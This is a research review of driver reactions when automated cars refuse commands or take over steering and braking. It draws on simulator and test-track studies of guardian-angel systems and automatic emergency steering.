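# How drivers react when an automated car overrides their commands

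## What it means for a car to override its driver

An automated car overrides its driver when it acts against something the driver has told it to do, or takes control of the steering or brakes from the driver. Ordinary cars already do this in small ways. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure while the driver presses hard on the pedal, and most drivers barely notice. Cars that can steer, brake and change lanes by themselves could override people more often and much more noticeably, and nobody knows very well how people will react. Few experiments have put someone in a self-driving car that refuses a live command. Most of the evidence comes from related cases: driving simulators, emergency steering, speed limiters, airliners, robots that refuse orders, and robotaxis whose passengers press a button to no effect.

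### One lane change, several responses

Suppose a woman on a motorway wants to move into the next lane. She flicks the indicator and begins to turn the wheel. A motorcycle is riding in her blind spot, and the car's sensors have detected it. The indicator and the turn of the wheel are both commands, a command being any input by which a person tells the vehicle what to do, whether by pedal, steering wheel, button or speech. In rising order of force, the car could respond in these ways:

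- It warns her. A light flashes in the mirror or a tone sounds, and the steering stays entirely with her.
- It resists through the wheel. A motor in the steering column pushes back against her turn, and she has to push harder to change lanes.
- It refuses. This requires a car that is doing the steering itself, so that the indicator works as a request for the car to change lanes. The car registers the request and stays where it is.
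- It steers back. She has already crossed the line, and the car turns the front wheels the other way against her hands.

A car that refuses a driver's command leaves it undone, while a car that steers back adds a movement in the opposite direction. Engineers and lawyers often use "override" for the reverse, when a person cancels what the machine is doing. This report calls that "overruling" and uses "override" only when a machine refuses or counteracts a person's command.

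People easily confuse two other events with an override. One is a takeover request, in which the car asks the driver to resume driving because it is nearing the limit of what it can handle. This shifts control to the driver, unlike an override. The other is a fault, such as a broken indicator switch or software that fails to register the press, which keeps the car in its lane even though it hasn't refused the command. To the driver, a fault looks the same as a silent refusal. For the first few seconds, it also looks the same as a car that has accepted the command and is waiting for a motorcycle to pass.

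### The SAE levels

The car industry describes how much of the driving a machine does on a six-level scale, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) and known to engineers by the document's number, J3016. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 system handles both, while the person watches the road and remains the driver. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. A Level 4 car also works only under set conditions, but it needs no such person. If something goes wrong, it brings itself to a safe stop, for instance on the hard shoulder. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere an ordinary driver could. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026)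 describe the scale as still the prevalent one. They report complaints about its clarity but think a clearly better one would be hard to devise.

The levels specify who does the driving, but not whose command takes effect when the person and the car conflict. At Levels 1 to 3, SAE International expects the system to disengage immediately when the person asks. At Levels 4 and 5, the car may delay disengaging. A car in the middle of a tight curve might return the steering gradually, as the person's handling of the wheel shows that they are fully engaged, and a car in a high-speed convoy with small gaps might leave the convoy first. Momentary interventions such as automatic emergency braking fall outside the levels because they don't do any part of the driving on a sustained basis. A Level 0 car can therefore override its driver, and a higher level doesn't by itself mean more overriding. SAE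 International objects to the word "autonomous" because the most advanced systems follow algorithms and "otherwise obey the commands of users", a description that fits poorly when a car detects a command and doesn't carry it out.

### Who has the last word

*Driving automation* (Young, Stanton and Harris, 2007) distinguishes between hard and soft automation, a distinction borrowed from aviation, where Airbus and Boeing had taken different approaches. Hard automation has final authority and can override the person. Soft automation may warn the person or make a control stiffer, but it gives way if the person persists. The paper classes anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control as hard, and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, as soft. *Driving aviation forward* (Banks, Plant and Stanton) classes automatic emergency braking as hard and lane keeping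 assist as soft, since lane keeping assist nudges the car back between the lines but the driver can overrule it at any point.

The boundary between soft and hard systems is not sharp. A steering wheel that resists the driver is soft if she can push through it and hard if the motor is too strong for her, so the boundary depends partly on her strength. Young and colleagues concede that the two types may be ends of a continuum. Researchers also differ on whether an off switch matters. Banks and colleagues describe traction control as hard partly because drivers can't switch it off, whereas Young and colleagues set aside whether a driver can disarm a system beforehand and look at who prevails once it acts. The second approach is more useful for studying overrides, because a driver who could have disabled the lane system last week still can't overrule it when there is a motorcycle beside her.

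Young and colleagues prefer soft automation for most of what they call driving tasks because those tasks depend on context. Anti-lock brakes need to measure only what the wheels are doing, but a system that judges a manoeuvre has to infer why the driver is making it. If the woman is swerving around a ladder that has fallen off a van, a car that has detected the motorcycle but missed the ladder will push her towards the ladder. Similarly, the FAA's older *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, lists among its minimum requirements that people can overrule an automated system by hand.

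By contrast, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues (2018) argue in *Designing a Guardian Angel* that a car that detects a threat and has a way of avoiding it is "ethically obliged to intervene". Radar works in fog and darkness, where a driver can't see, and a crash can develop too quickly for any warning to help. The two positions are probably closer than they look, because Young and colleagues also accept hard automation where context makes no difference. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often a car has enough information about the situation to be trusted with the final decision.

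Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up a finer scale, with ten levels, in 1978 for remotely operated undersea machines. The table paraphrases these levels, adds an eleventh step that came later, and applies them all to the lane change.

| Level | Who decides | In the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything | She checks the blind spot herself |
| 2–4 | The computer offers all the options, then a few, then a single suggestion | At level 4, a display recommends waiting |
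| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The car offers to hold the lane, and she presses a button to agree |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the human vetoes in a limited time | The car will steer back in two seconds unless she cancels |
| 6.5 | The computer announces its action and carries it out | A voice announces the correction as the car steers back |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the human | The car steers back, and a message follows |
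| 8 | The computer acts and informs the human only if asked | She has to look up what happened |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to | She may never find out |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the human | The car steers back, whatever she does |

Toshiyuki Inagaki and his collaborators proposed level 6.5 in 1998. In *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), a Japanese introduction, Inagaki (2018) explains that an important level was missing between 6 and 7, in theory and in practice. Level 6.5 suits emergencies, where a veto would take too long but a few words might still keep the driver from being surprised.

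The scale is an imperfect fit for overrides because Sheridan and Verplank mostly pictured a computer proposing actions for a person to approve or veto. No level directly describes a machine vetoing a person's command. Levels 7 to 9 also differ only in what the person learns about an action the computer has already taken, so a silent correction ranks as more automated than an explained one even if the car moves in the same way. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made the scheme more flexible by applying levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Under this scheme, a blind-spot warning is highly automated in the first two functions but hardly automated in the last two.

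Maurer and colleagues add duration, which is missing from all of this. Their taxonomy places assistance systems from several kinds of transport on a grid. One axis shows the degree of intervention, in categories based on Sheridan and Verplank, and the other shows how long the intervention lasts. Some cells contain car systems, some contain nothing useful, and others contain systems from outside the car industry that can override an operator for a certain time. Maurer and colleagues say that such hard automation already exists in Airbus aircraft and trains. Duration matters for the lane change because a half-second correction and a car that keeps control of the steering for the next ten minutes may be at the same level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, yet drivers would probably react to them differently.

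Maurer and colleagues also separate safety functions, which are always active, from comfort functions, which the driver can switch on and off. Keeping the woman away from the motorcycle is a safety function. If the car instead kept her in the lane because her exit was coming up, that would be a comfort function, and she might judge the same tug on the wheel quite differently.

### Trust, acceptance and the feeling of control

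The question of how drivers react covers at least five different things. John Lee and Katrina See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Acceptance is the willingness to have a system and use it. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) defines the sense of agency as the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. Perceived control is the belief that one could change what happens, whether or not one does. Reactance, a term from the psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory, is the urge to restore a freedom that one feels somebody has taken away, and it often shows as anger or defiance.

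Trust, acceptance and resentment do not always go together. If the car refuses to change lanes because it has detected a motorcycle that the driver missed, she has good reason to trust it more than before once the motorcycle passes her window. She may still resent it, and look for a chance to change lanes by hand just to show that she can. Another driver might accept the system without trusting it much, keeping it switched on because his insurer gives a discount for it.

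A driver's sense of agency can also differ from her perceived control, though less obviously. According to Wen and colleagues, people compare what they expected with what happens, and reaching an intended goal can preserve the feeling of agency even when the details of the movement don't match. They suggest that in a car with shared control, this feeling may depend critically on whether the car moves as the driver intends. A driver whose car makes small corrections to her steering without alerting her could therefore feel fully in charge while having no power to stop them. With a soft system, she may let the wheel turn under her hands and not feel that she made the movement, yet know that she could have prevented it.

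Researchers measure most of this by asking people questions. They have people rate their trust before and after a drive, or say how useful a system is and whether they would want it in their own car. To measure perceived control, they can ask whether a person could have stopped what happened, and to measure reactance, they can ask about anger and the objections that came to mind. For agency, Wen and colleagues describe yes-or-no questions and ratings of felt control from 1 to 7, along with indirect methods such as intentional binding, which uses people's judgements of when an action and its effect occurred. They also warn that participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently even when the experience was much the same.

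Behaviour provides an ambiguous check, because a driver who steers against the car may be defiant or merely startled, and the torque on the wheel could be identical in both cases. Some researchers instead run vignette studies, in which people judge a written or filmed scene. These studies are cheap and safe, and they can show which refusals by the car people consider reasonable, but they are a poor guide to what someone does when a real steering wheel pulls against their hands.

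### Five questions for comparing the cases

Speed limiters, airliners and robots that refuse orders differ from self-driving cars in so many ways that judging how similar they are overall would mean little. They are easier to compare using five narrower questions.

1. Could the person see the hazard? The woman couldn't see the motorcycle when she indicated, but she can once it passes, and then she has evidence that the car was right. If the hazard never becomes visible, she has only the car's message to go on.

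2. Was there time to explain? A car that declines to start a lane change has several seconds to give its reason. A car that is about to hit something has almost none, and any explanation has to come during the manoeuvre or after it.

3. Could the person insist? This is the difference between hard and soft automation as it feels from the driver's seat. Pressing the indicator a second time might make the car comply, or do nothing. It also matters whether she knows which of the two to expect.

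4. Did the machine give a reason? A justification is the reason for refusing or overriding, as distinct from a description of what the machine is doing. "Staying in lane" is a description. "Motorcycle beside you" is a justification, and it is also something she can check.

5. Was the machine right? A false intervention is an override or refusal in a situation where the person's command was safe, for example because the sensors mistook a shadow for a motorcycle. Experimenters can arrange for the machine to be right every time, and the reactions they then record may say little about a car that is sometimes wrong. The fallen ladder is a harder case, because there the car is correct about the motorcycle and may still choose the worse manoeuvre.

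## A car that takes over to prevent a crash or a missed turn

The experiments closest to a self-driving car overriding its driver come from Bosch, the German car-parts manufacturer, and Ulm University. Maurer and colleagues think a car is obliged to intervene when it can avoid a crash, and in 2018 they tested whether drivers would tolerate this. Their work was part of KoFFI, a project on cooperation between drivers and automated cars. The German research ministry funded the project, which ran from November 2016 to October 2019. Stuttgart Media University's *KoFFI* lists Bosch as the coordinator and Daimler among the partners.

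According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Safely on the road as a man-machine team*, the KoFFI car usually made suggestions, which the driver could reject at any time. The only exception was when an accident was imminent, for instance because the driver had overlooked someone while turning. A "guardian angel" function would then take over and bring the car to a controlled stop. Maurer's studies tested how drivers felt about this kind of takeover, and whether they would also accept a car that overrode them to correct an ordinary mistake.

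### Two overrides in a simulator

The researchers recruited twelve men and twelve women from Bosch and from Pforzheim University of Applied Sciences. Twenty of the 24 were under 40, and all but one described their affinity for technology as high or very high. They sat in the cockpit of a BMW 3 Series with screens in front and behind. One camera filmed their faces and hands, and another filmed their feet. Before the test drives, an experimenter told them about a new assistance system that could intervene in hazardous situations.

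Each person drove two routes to the town of Renningen, in varying order. One route ended at a T-junction with a stop line. As soon as the driver pulled away, a police car crossed at high speed, and the simulated car braked by itself and steered slightly left to avoid it.

On the other route, the experimenters asked people to photograph the simulated landscape and write a message to a friend on their phones. This was meant to make them miss a sign for a left turn, and all 24 missed it. At the last possible moment, the car braked hard and turned left by itself. A town sign for Renningen just past the junction let the driver see that the car had taken the right road.

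On each route, half the drivers heard a double beep, repeated once, like the alert from a current emergency braking system. The other half heard a spoken reason. After the police car, for example, the voice told them that the car had to override them to prevent an accident. Both started when the braking did, so no driver got advance warning.

Maurer and colleagues treat this as a comparison between a safety function and a comfort function, but the two overrides also differed in other ways. The forced turn involved hard braking and a sharp change of direction, and it came while drivers were busy with their phones. Some may have disliked the way the car turned more than the reason for it. The forced turn was also easier to avoid, because a car that knows the route can tell the driver to turn left a kilometre ahead, as any satnav does, whereas nobody could have warned the drivers about the police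 car much earlier.

### What drivers did during the overrides

When the car braked for the police car, the drivers who heard the beep hardly reacted, though some said "oh" or "oops". The foot camera showed that most drivers, with either kind of feedback, kept pressing the accelerator throughout the manoeuvre. They had only just pulled away, and the manoeuvre may have been over before they understood what was happening, so they don't seem to have been defying the car. This is still a problem for designers, because a car that returns control while the driver is pressing the accelerator will set off again at once.

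Some of the drivers who heard the voice lifted their foot as soon as it began. They then waited longer than the others before driving on, and one asked, "may I now drive again?" Participants were generally unsure whether they could take back control once the car had taken over. Hearing the voice explain why the car had acted didn't make this clearer.

In the forced turn, by contrast, people in both feedback groups worked against the car by steering the other way, braking or pressing the accelerator. They thought they were supposed to go straight on, so the car seemed to them to be leaving the route for no reason. The videos can't show who was resisting and who was merely startled. Trials of emergency steering systems, where drivers also steer against the car, measure the forces much more precisely. Conflict over the steering does seem to affect what drivers think of the car. *Linking Behaviour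 and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports that drivers of a partially automated car felt less understood by it the more its steering torque conflicted with theirs.

After the forced turn, drivers who had heard only the beep looked confused or frightened, while those who had heard the voice all smiled or laughed. Several people answered the voice with "ok" or "thank you". One man, who believed he had the police car under control, told it, "don't talk nonsense! You're lying!" Yet every driver who heard the voice in the police-car scenario said afterwards that they would like the function in their own car, so he must have too. He apparently accepted the system without much trust in its judgement.

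### Beep or voice

Of the 24 drivers, 23 wanted the crash-preventing function in their car. The other driver had heard the beep, thought he had been in control, and said the sound made him think he had done something wrong. Drivers disagreed about the forced turn. One liked it because he or she often got lost, another objected to the feeling of being in an emergency, and a third worried about losing driving skills. Maurer's later dissertation reports only 50% acceptance of the forced turn.

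The kind of feedback mattered most when the reason for the override wasn't obvious. After the police car, drivers generally liked what they heard, although three in the beep group would have preferred speech. After the forced turn, eight of the twelve who heard the beep called it a poor method because it gave no concrete hint about what the car was doing. Only two of the twelve who heard the voice were unhappy with it. On both routes, drivers also rated the voice higher in a questionnaire about how practical and attractive the system seemed.

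Mental workload showed no such difference. The drivers filled in the NASA Task Load Index, which combines six ratings, including demand, effort and frustration, into a score from 0 to 100.

| Override | Beep | Voice | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for the police car | 39.0 | 37.8 | 0.79 |
| Forced left turn | 58.3 | 52.3 | 0.51 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the study had only twelve people per group, and their scores varied widely (one driver who heard the voice during the forced turn scored 5 and another scored 90). It would probably have missed a gap smaller than about 20 points. The higher scores for the forced turn are weak evidence about overrides, since those drivers were also typing on their phones.

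Testing a car that took over silently would also have been useful. Every driver got at least a beep, so the study can compare a reason with a signal but can't show the effect of the signal itself. Of the 24 drivers, 23 wanted the car to go further and warn them before it took control. The other thought such notices could become annoying.

### Why only eight would hand over control

At the end of the session, the drivers answered five open questions about autonomy, responsibility and trust. Maurer and colleagues concluded from the answers that only eight of the 24 drivers were willing to hand control to the car in critical situations. Ten were undecided or said it would depend, and six wanted to drive without automation. The researchers think this contradicts the wish of 23 drivers for a guardian angel, and take the contradiction as evidence that people have unsettled ideas about their role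 in an automated car.

The contradiction is probably smaller than it looks. The figure of 23 comes from a direct question about a function that people had just experienced. The researchers got the figure of eight by sorting free-text answers to a much vaguer question, which asked what a trustworthy system is and whether trust in technology differs from trust in a human. Drivers also gave their opinion of the crash-preventing function right after it had saved them, but wrote about trust only after they had all been through the forced turn as well.

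People may also see a car that backs them up as different from one that drives for them. The guardian angel takes control for a few seconds because the driver has made a mistake, and the driver doesn't have to agree at that moment. "Handing over control" suggests a decision by the driver, perhaps for longer, and perhaps with some responsibility for the outcome. This distinction would fit with the responses, since six people wanted to drive without automation but only one turned down the guardian angel, so at least five of the six wanted it.

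Some of the disagreement is real, though. One driver wrote that the car should "stand above my orders", provided its decisions were correct. Another called the system "stubborn" and was uncomfortable that a machine which couldn't be overruled seemed to have a will of its own. Many of the favourable answers depended on the machine being completely reliable. When asked what they would do if the system behaved erratically and they lost trust in it, fourteen drivers said they would stop using it, two said they would use it again and eight gave no clear answer. These answers are predictions, because the simulated car never made a mistake, and in both scenarios the driver could soon see that it had been right.

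The sample probably made the results more favourable as well. The participants worked for a company that develops driver assistance, and nearly all of them liked technology, so they were more likely than most people to welcome a new assistance system in their employer's simulator. Maurer worked for Bosch from 2016 to 2020, according to Ulm University's *Dr Steffen Maurer*. The result of 23 out of 24 still has some value, but it is a poor estimate of how many drivers in general would say yes.

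### Overriding another driver

Most drivers think they drive better than average, so their answers about when a car should override them may be biased. In *Playing Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Scatturin and Rukzio (2019) tried to get around this by having people override somebody else. They recruited 25 drivers at Ulm University to play a computer game in which they watched a car from above and could see its speed, the weather, and whether its driver was attentive, distracted or tired. Over fifteen levels, the car's driver did things like speeding, tailgating and drifting off the road.

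The players could switch on the car's automation at any moment, and doing so always prevented an accident. They earned a point for every second they left it off, and a crash ended the level. A list of high scores hung in the room. Players therefore had a reason to leave the driver alone unless they thought he was in danger. Afterwards, they said whether they would want a system to intervene in their own driving in the same situations.

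| Situation | Players who overrode the driver in the game (of 25) | Players who wanted this in their own car (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting off the road | 25 | 25 |
| Changing lanes with a car in the blind spot | 24 | 24 |
| Indicating with a car in the blind spot | 22 | 13 |
| Tailgating while tired (own car: tired or distracted) | 25 | 21 |
| Tailgating on purpose | 23 | 10 |
| Driving very fast in good weather | 0 | 1 |

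The lane change is almost the same as the one with the woman and the motorcycle, and hardly anyone disagreed about it. When the driver had only switched on the indicator, most players still intervened, but only about half wanted a car to do this to them. A driver who indicates may be about to check the mirror or may be waiting for a gap. A refusal is therefore hard to time, because while the car still has time to explain it, the driver may not have done anything wrong.

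Players wanted overrides much more often for unintentional behavior than for deliberate behavior. For their own cars, 21 players wanted an override if they tailgated because they were tired or distracted, but only ten if they did it on purpose. The numbers were 15 and six for speeding, and 19 and five for weaving within the lane. Many of these drivers wanted a car to correct their slips but not their decisions, even bad ones, and most commands that a self-driving car refuses will be deliberate.

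Maurer and colleagues attribute the gap between the two columns to drivers' overconfidence. That is plausible, but so are other explanations. A driver may be tailgating because he is about to overtake, which someone watching can't tell. Overriding someone in a game also has minor consequences, since the player loses only a few points and nobody takes a steering wheel out of his hands. One participant said they might allow more interventions after experiencing some.

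The researchers were surprised that all 25 players intervened when the driver was going much too slowly, although only one wanted this for himself or herself. This mismatch is also less surprising than it seems, because by that stage another car was tailgating the slow one. Before the tailgating car appeared, only two players had intervened, which is very close to what they wanted for their own cars.

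The scoring also had side effects. The two players who let the deliberate tailgating continue took the top two places on the list. Some players found they could avoid a crash and still collect points by repeatedly switching the automation on and off, so the researchers couldn't analyse how long the overrides lasted.

The players also looked at a drawing of a driver about to miss a turn. Only one of the 25 would have made the car take the turn if the driver was attentive, but 16 would have if the driver was distracted. The result for distracted drivers agrees fairly well with the 2018 simulator study, in which all the drivers were distracted and about half accepted the forced turn. Acceptance therefore depends on more than whether an override is for safety or convenience. People are much more willing to accept an override for convenience if the driver hasn't noticed something, presumably because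 an attentive driver who goes straight on may have changed his mind about where to go.

All 25 players wanted a guardian angel in their car, and most said it should intervene only when danger was highly certain. Their two most common requests were an off switch and a way to personalise the system, for example by setting how far over the speed limit they could drive before it intervened.

### Aggressive drivers and overcautious cars

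For his dissertation, *Guardian angel* (2022), Maurer returned to a driving simulator to test situations from the game. Drivers again accepted overrides in dangerous situations. In non-critical ones, their acceptance varied with how they assessed their own driving and was significantly correlated with how aggressively they drove. Maurer concludes that the system works as a guardian angel when the danger is serious, but in milder situations can seem overprotective and frustrate drivers who feel patronised.

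This correlation makes the first study's narrow sample more of a concern. If drivers' reactions to a non-critical override depend on their driving style, a result like "half of drivers accept it" will vary with who is in the sample. The correlation is also a problem for manufacturers, because a car that intervenes in risky but not yet critical driving will intervene most often with aggressive drivers. *Automated Driving Vehicle Functionality as Guardian Angel* (2024) describes a design, aimed particularly at older drivers, that avoids much of this problem. The system stays in the background, acts only in safety-critical situations and explains why it acted.

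A car could also object to a non-critical command and then let the driver insist. Stampf, Colley and colleagues tested this in *Examining Psychological Conflict-Handling Strategies for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2024), where 36 people in virtual reality had two minutes to reach a bakery before it closed. When they first tried to exceed the speed limit, the car asked them not to, in one of eleven ways. They kept to the limit in five of the 396 drives where it objected. The satnav predicted that they would arrive a minute late at legal speeds, so the task practically required speeding, and people might be easier to persuade on an ordinary trip. Still, an objection that drivers can dismiss by pressing a button again is no substitute for an override when the car has to prevent something.

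### Nine takeovers in twelve minutes

Drivers reacted much less positively in a study at University College Cork. For *Handing over the keys*, Linehan, Murphy and colleagues (2019) put twelve experienced drivers in a full-size Volkswagen Polo surrounded by screens. Each person drove for about twelve minutes in a normal car and about twelve in one that took evasive action, then gave a long interview.

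The second car took control nine times, for instance when a pedestrian crossed the road or a vehicle reversed out of a driveway. A tone sounded, and the steering wheel, accelerator, brake and clutch stopped working. After 5 to 30 seconds, a bell signalled that the controls worked again. Drivers got no explanation from the car. The takeovers came at fixed points whatever the driver did, but the researchers had told drivers that complex algorithms would calculate when the car needed to take over, and that it might not do so at all, depending on how well they drove.

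Most of the drivers disliked losing control, and some said that they would hate it or that it was scary. One swore at technology and told the interviewer, "I can do this". Drivers commented most negatively on takeovers that seemed unnecessary. One said, "If there was danger I didn't see it", and wondered what they had missed. Drivers minded much less when the danger was obvious and they had been slow to react. One was relieved when the car stopped for somebody who had dashed into the road.

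The takeovers also made people doubt themselves. Drivers said they felt judged, or were annoyed at themselves for missing a hazard. One imagined being shaky when given back control after a near-crash and wondering, "should I be driving?" Drivers generally reported paying more attention with the system on, in one case "because I didn't want it to take over". The usual worry is that automation makes drivers complacent, and Linehan and colleagues warn that the extra attention may fade as the novelty wears off.

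The instructions probably caused some of this. If an experimenter says that the car will take over depending on the quality of your driving, and it then takes over nine times, you will naturally conclude that you are driving badly. The researchers also admit that they exaggerated the danger so people would experience many takeovers in a short time. Real drivers would meet a guardian angel much less often and would have no reason to take a takeover as a judgment of their driving.

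The Cork study, however, comes closer to testing a car that is sometimes wrong. Since the takeovers ignored what the driver was doing, the car would have locked the controls even if the driver had already begun to brake in good time, which would be a false intervention. The normal drive contained the same kinds of hazard, and the researchers varied the order of the two drives, so some people had already dealt with such hazards by themselves. Their insistence that the car hadn't needed to take over can't be put down to overconfidence alone.

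Despite this, several of the drivers were in favour of the technology. One said "100%", but thought everyone should have it, "just not me". Linehan and colleagues think people answered as if the problems they had complained about were already fixed. The same may be true of the drivers at Bosch, who said yes to a function that had worked perfectly the one time they needed it. The Cork drivers tended to prefer a car that added to their own response, for example by braking harder when they braked. One hoped such a system might gain the driver "that extra half second or something".

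The lack of explanations probably accounts for some of the difference between the Cork and Bosch results. Plattform Lernende Systeme reports that in research by KoFFI, eight in ten drivers broke off an automated overtaking manoeuvre in fog if the car gave no explanation, and later experiments have looked at when an explanation should come. But at Bosch, nearly all the drivers who got only a beep still wanted the crash-preventing function. They had experienced one such override instead of nine, the danger was obvious, and nobody had told them that the override reflected on their driving. The Cork researchers also interviewed people at length, which brings out more complaints than a yes-or-no question does. The studies had only 24 and twelve participants, too few to show how much each of these differences contributed.

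In both simulators the person was driving and the car took over. When a self-driving car refuses a command, the car already has control and the person is trying to change what it does. In a 2023 simulator study with 18 drivers, Dixon, Schneider and colleagues compared something close to these two situations. People reacted more negatively when the car blocked their input than when it took control away from them (p = 0.046). They were again more positive about interventions in safety-critical scenarios (p = 0.021), and more willing to let the car have control there. The result for blocked input only just reaches the usual threshold for significance and comes from very few people. If it holds up, drivers would find refusals less acceptable than the guardian-angel studies suggest.

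## Automatic emergency steering and drivers who steer against it

When a car steers itself to avoid a crash, drivers often tighten their grip or turn the wheel back, which engineers call counter-steering. This can make the car hit the obstacle it was steering around. Some of the drivers at Bosch counter-steered against a forced left turn. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) studied the problem in interactIVe, an EU project on driver assistance. Their most drastic remedy was to disconnect the steering wheel for half a second.

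### When it is too late to brake

Rüger, Nitsch and Färber point out in *Automatic evasion seen from the opposing traffic* that emergency steering can still prevent a crash when a car no longer has room to stop. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 100 km/h, or 28 metres a second, needs 43 metres to stop if it brakes at 9 m/s², about the best it can do on a dry road. It therefore has to start braking at least 1.5 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle. Moving two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes only about 0.9 seconds, so the car can still steer around the obstacle for a short time after it is too late to brake. At 50 km/h the car can wait to brake until about 0.8 seconds before impact, and steering no longer has an advantage.

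The drawback is that a swerve takes the car out of its lane, perhaps into oncoming traffic. Rüger and colleagues note that this makes it harder to assess controllability, or whether an ordinary driver can keep the car safe when the system acts wrongly.

### How drivers undo the manoeuvre

When the car's sensors detect an obstacle, its computer divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. If that time falls below a set limit, a motor in the steering column applies torque to the steering wheel. In an ordinary car, a steel shaft links the steering wheel to the road wheels, so the motor has to move the driver's arms as well. When the wheel jerks, the driver stiffens or pulls it back. The road wheels then turn less than the computer planned, and the car doesn't move far enough to the side.

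Fricke, Schieben and colleagues (2015), in *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, tested 40 people in a simulator with a collision that they couldn't avoid. On the first drive, most of them held the wheel firmly or counter-steered, and most didn't realise that the car had intervened. Fricke and colleagues compare the reaction to a reflex. Drivers who steer against the car therefore aren't necessarily objecting to the intervention, because they may not know that it happened.

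On a second drive, the researchers told people to hold the wheel loosely, and significantly more of them did. This shows that drivers can suppress the reaction when they expect the manoeuvre, but they are unlikely to keep a loose grip for years in case the car needs to swerve. Fricke and colleagues suggest warning drivers shortly before the system acts, which leaves very little time to respond.

### Using more force

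*Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, by Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, summarises three DLR experiments aimed at finding a better design. Earlier trials in the project had shown that drivers could cancel a weak torque almost completely, so the first experiment used a strong one of up to 9.9 newton metres, roughly the pull of a five-kilogram weight hanging from the rim of the wheel.

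Forty people drove along a simulated rural road at 100 km/h, believing the study was about distraction. A vehicle appeared 2.1 seconds ahead of them. Ten drivers got no help, and all crashed. For the other thirty, the car began to steer left 1.4 seconds before impact, but only twelve avoided the crash. The car had to move 1.85 metres sideways to avoid the vehicle, and the average sideways movement was less than this in every group.

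Some drivers got a warning 0.7 seconds before the car steered. Five of the ten who felt two short tugs of the wheel to the left avoided the crash, compared with four of the ten who heard a beep and three of the ten who got no warning. Chance could easily produce differences of this size in such small groups.

The same thirty drivers later experienced a false intervention, in which the car steered left for no reason while traffic approached in the other lane. Twenty of them drifted more than 0.85 metres, which the researchers counted as leaving the lane. Six of the ten drivers who felt the tugs stayed in their lane, compared with three who got no warning and one who heard the beep. The tugs may have helped by showing which way the car was about to steer. Hesse and colleagues report a significant difference between the tugs and the beep, but it passes the usual threshold only on a one-sided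 test.

The torque was therefore too weak for most drivers when the car was right and too strong for most when it was wrong. Hesse and colleagues conclude that adjusting the torque alone won't solve the problem, at least in emergencies like these.

### Disconnecting the driver

In a steer-by-wire car, sensors measure how far the driver turns the steering wheel, and a motor turns the road wheels to match. Software can therefore briefly keep the driver's steering from moving the road wheels, which engineers call driver decoupling. DLR tried this on a test track with 45 people, who thought they were evaluating the steer-by-wire system itself. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues, 2014) appears to describe the same trial.

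The car drove at a steady 50 km/h in a lane between traffic cones until an obstacle appeared that covered half the lane. Fifteen drivers had no assistance. For another fifteen, the car applied a torque that they could resist, starting 1.6 seconds before impact. For the last fifteen, the car began steering at the same moment but ignored the steering wheel for half a second. During the next 0.3 seconds, drivers could regain the steering by turning against the car, and after that they regained it automatically.

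Every driver in the first two groups hit the obstacle. Those who could resist the torque moved 45 centimetres sideways on average, against 36 centimetres for those with no assistance, so the drivers cancelled nearly the whole manoeuvre by holding the wheel while they braked. Fourteen of the fifteen drivers whose steering wheel was disconnected missed the obstacle. The trial is good evidence that decoupling makes a swerve work, but it doesn't show that the car should have swerved, because at that speed a car that braked hard by itself at the same moment would have had about twice the distance it needed to stop.

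The false intervention came at 30 km/h, beside a gap in the cones. All fifteen drivers who could resist the torque kept the car in its lane, and it strayed by an average of 17 centimetres. Their firm grip, which had ruined the useful manoeuvre, protected them here. None of the drivers whose steering wheel was disconnected stayed in the lane, and their cars moved an average of 1.82 metres to the left.

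A third experiment tried to distinguish reflexive counter-steering from real disagreement. On the test track, drivers had counter-steered by less than 22 degrees when the intervention was needed and by more than 22 degrees when it wasn't. Hesse and colleagues therefore programmed a simulated car to ignore the driver's steering up to 22 degrees and return control beyond that. With this system, 37 of 42 drivers avoided a crash at 100 km/h, while all 15 drivers without it crashed. When the car steered unnecessarily, all 42 drivers regained control of the steering, but they took about 0.7 seconds on average, and every car left its lane.

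| Experiment | Steering design | Avoided the crash | Stayed in lane during the false intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Strong torque, driver connected | 12 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Test track | Torque, driver connected | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Test track | Driver disconnected for at least 0.5 seconds | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Simulator | Driver disconnected until counter-steering passed 22 degrees | 37 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

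Drivers in the third experiment responded differently depending on whether there was something to avoid. The car moved about three metres sideways when there was, but less than two metres when there wasn't. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that people check whether a manoeuvre is justified before they go along with it. If so, a driver's resistance in the first few tenths of a second is poor evidence of what she wants, and much weaker evidence than her later steering. But at 100 km/h there isn't time to wait for the later steering. Hesse and colleagues point out that even a driver who reacted within half a second would have drifted more than 0.85 metres.

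### Whether drivers would accept being disconnected

Hesse and colleagues report no ratings of trust or acceptance, so we can't tell from their experiments whether people would want a car that does this. When the intervention was justified, drivers coped well and easily took back the steering at the end. Many may not have understood what had happened, since most drivers in Fricke's simulator didn't notice an intervention even with the wheel still connected. Drivers are unlikely to be annoyed by an override they don't notice, but it won't give them a reason to trust the car.

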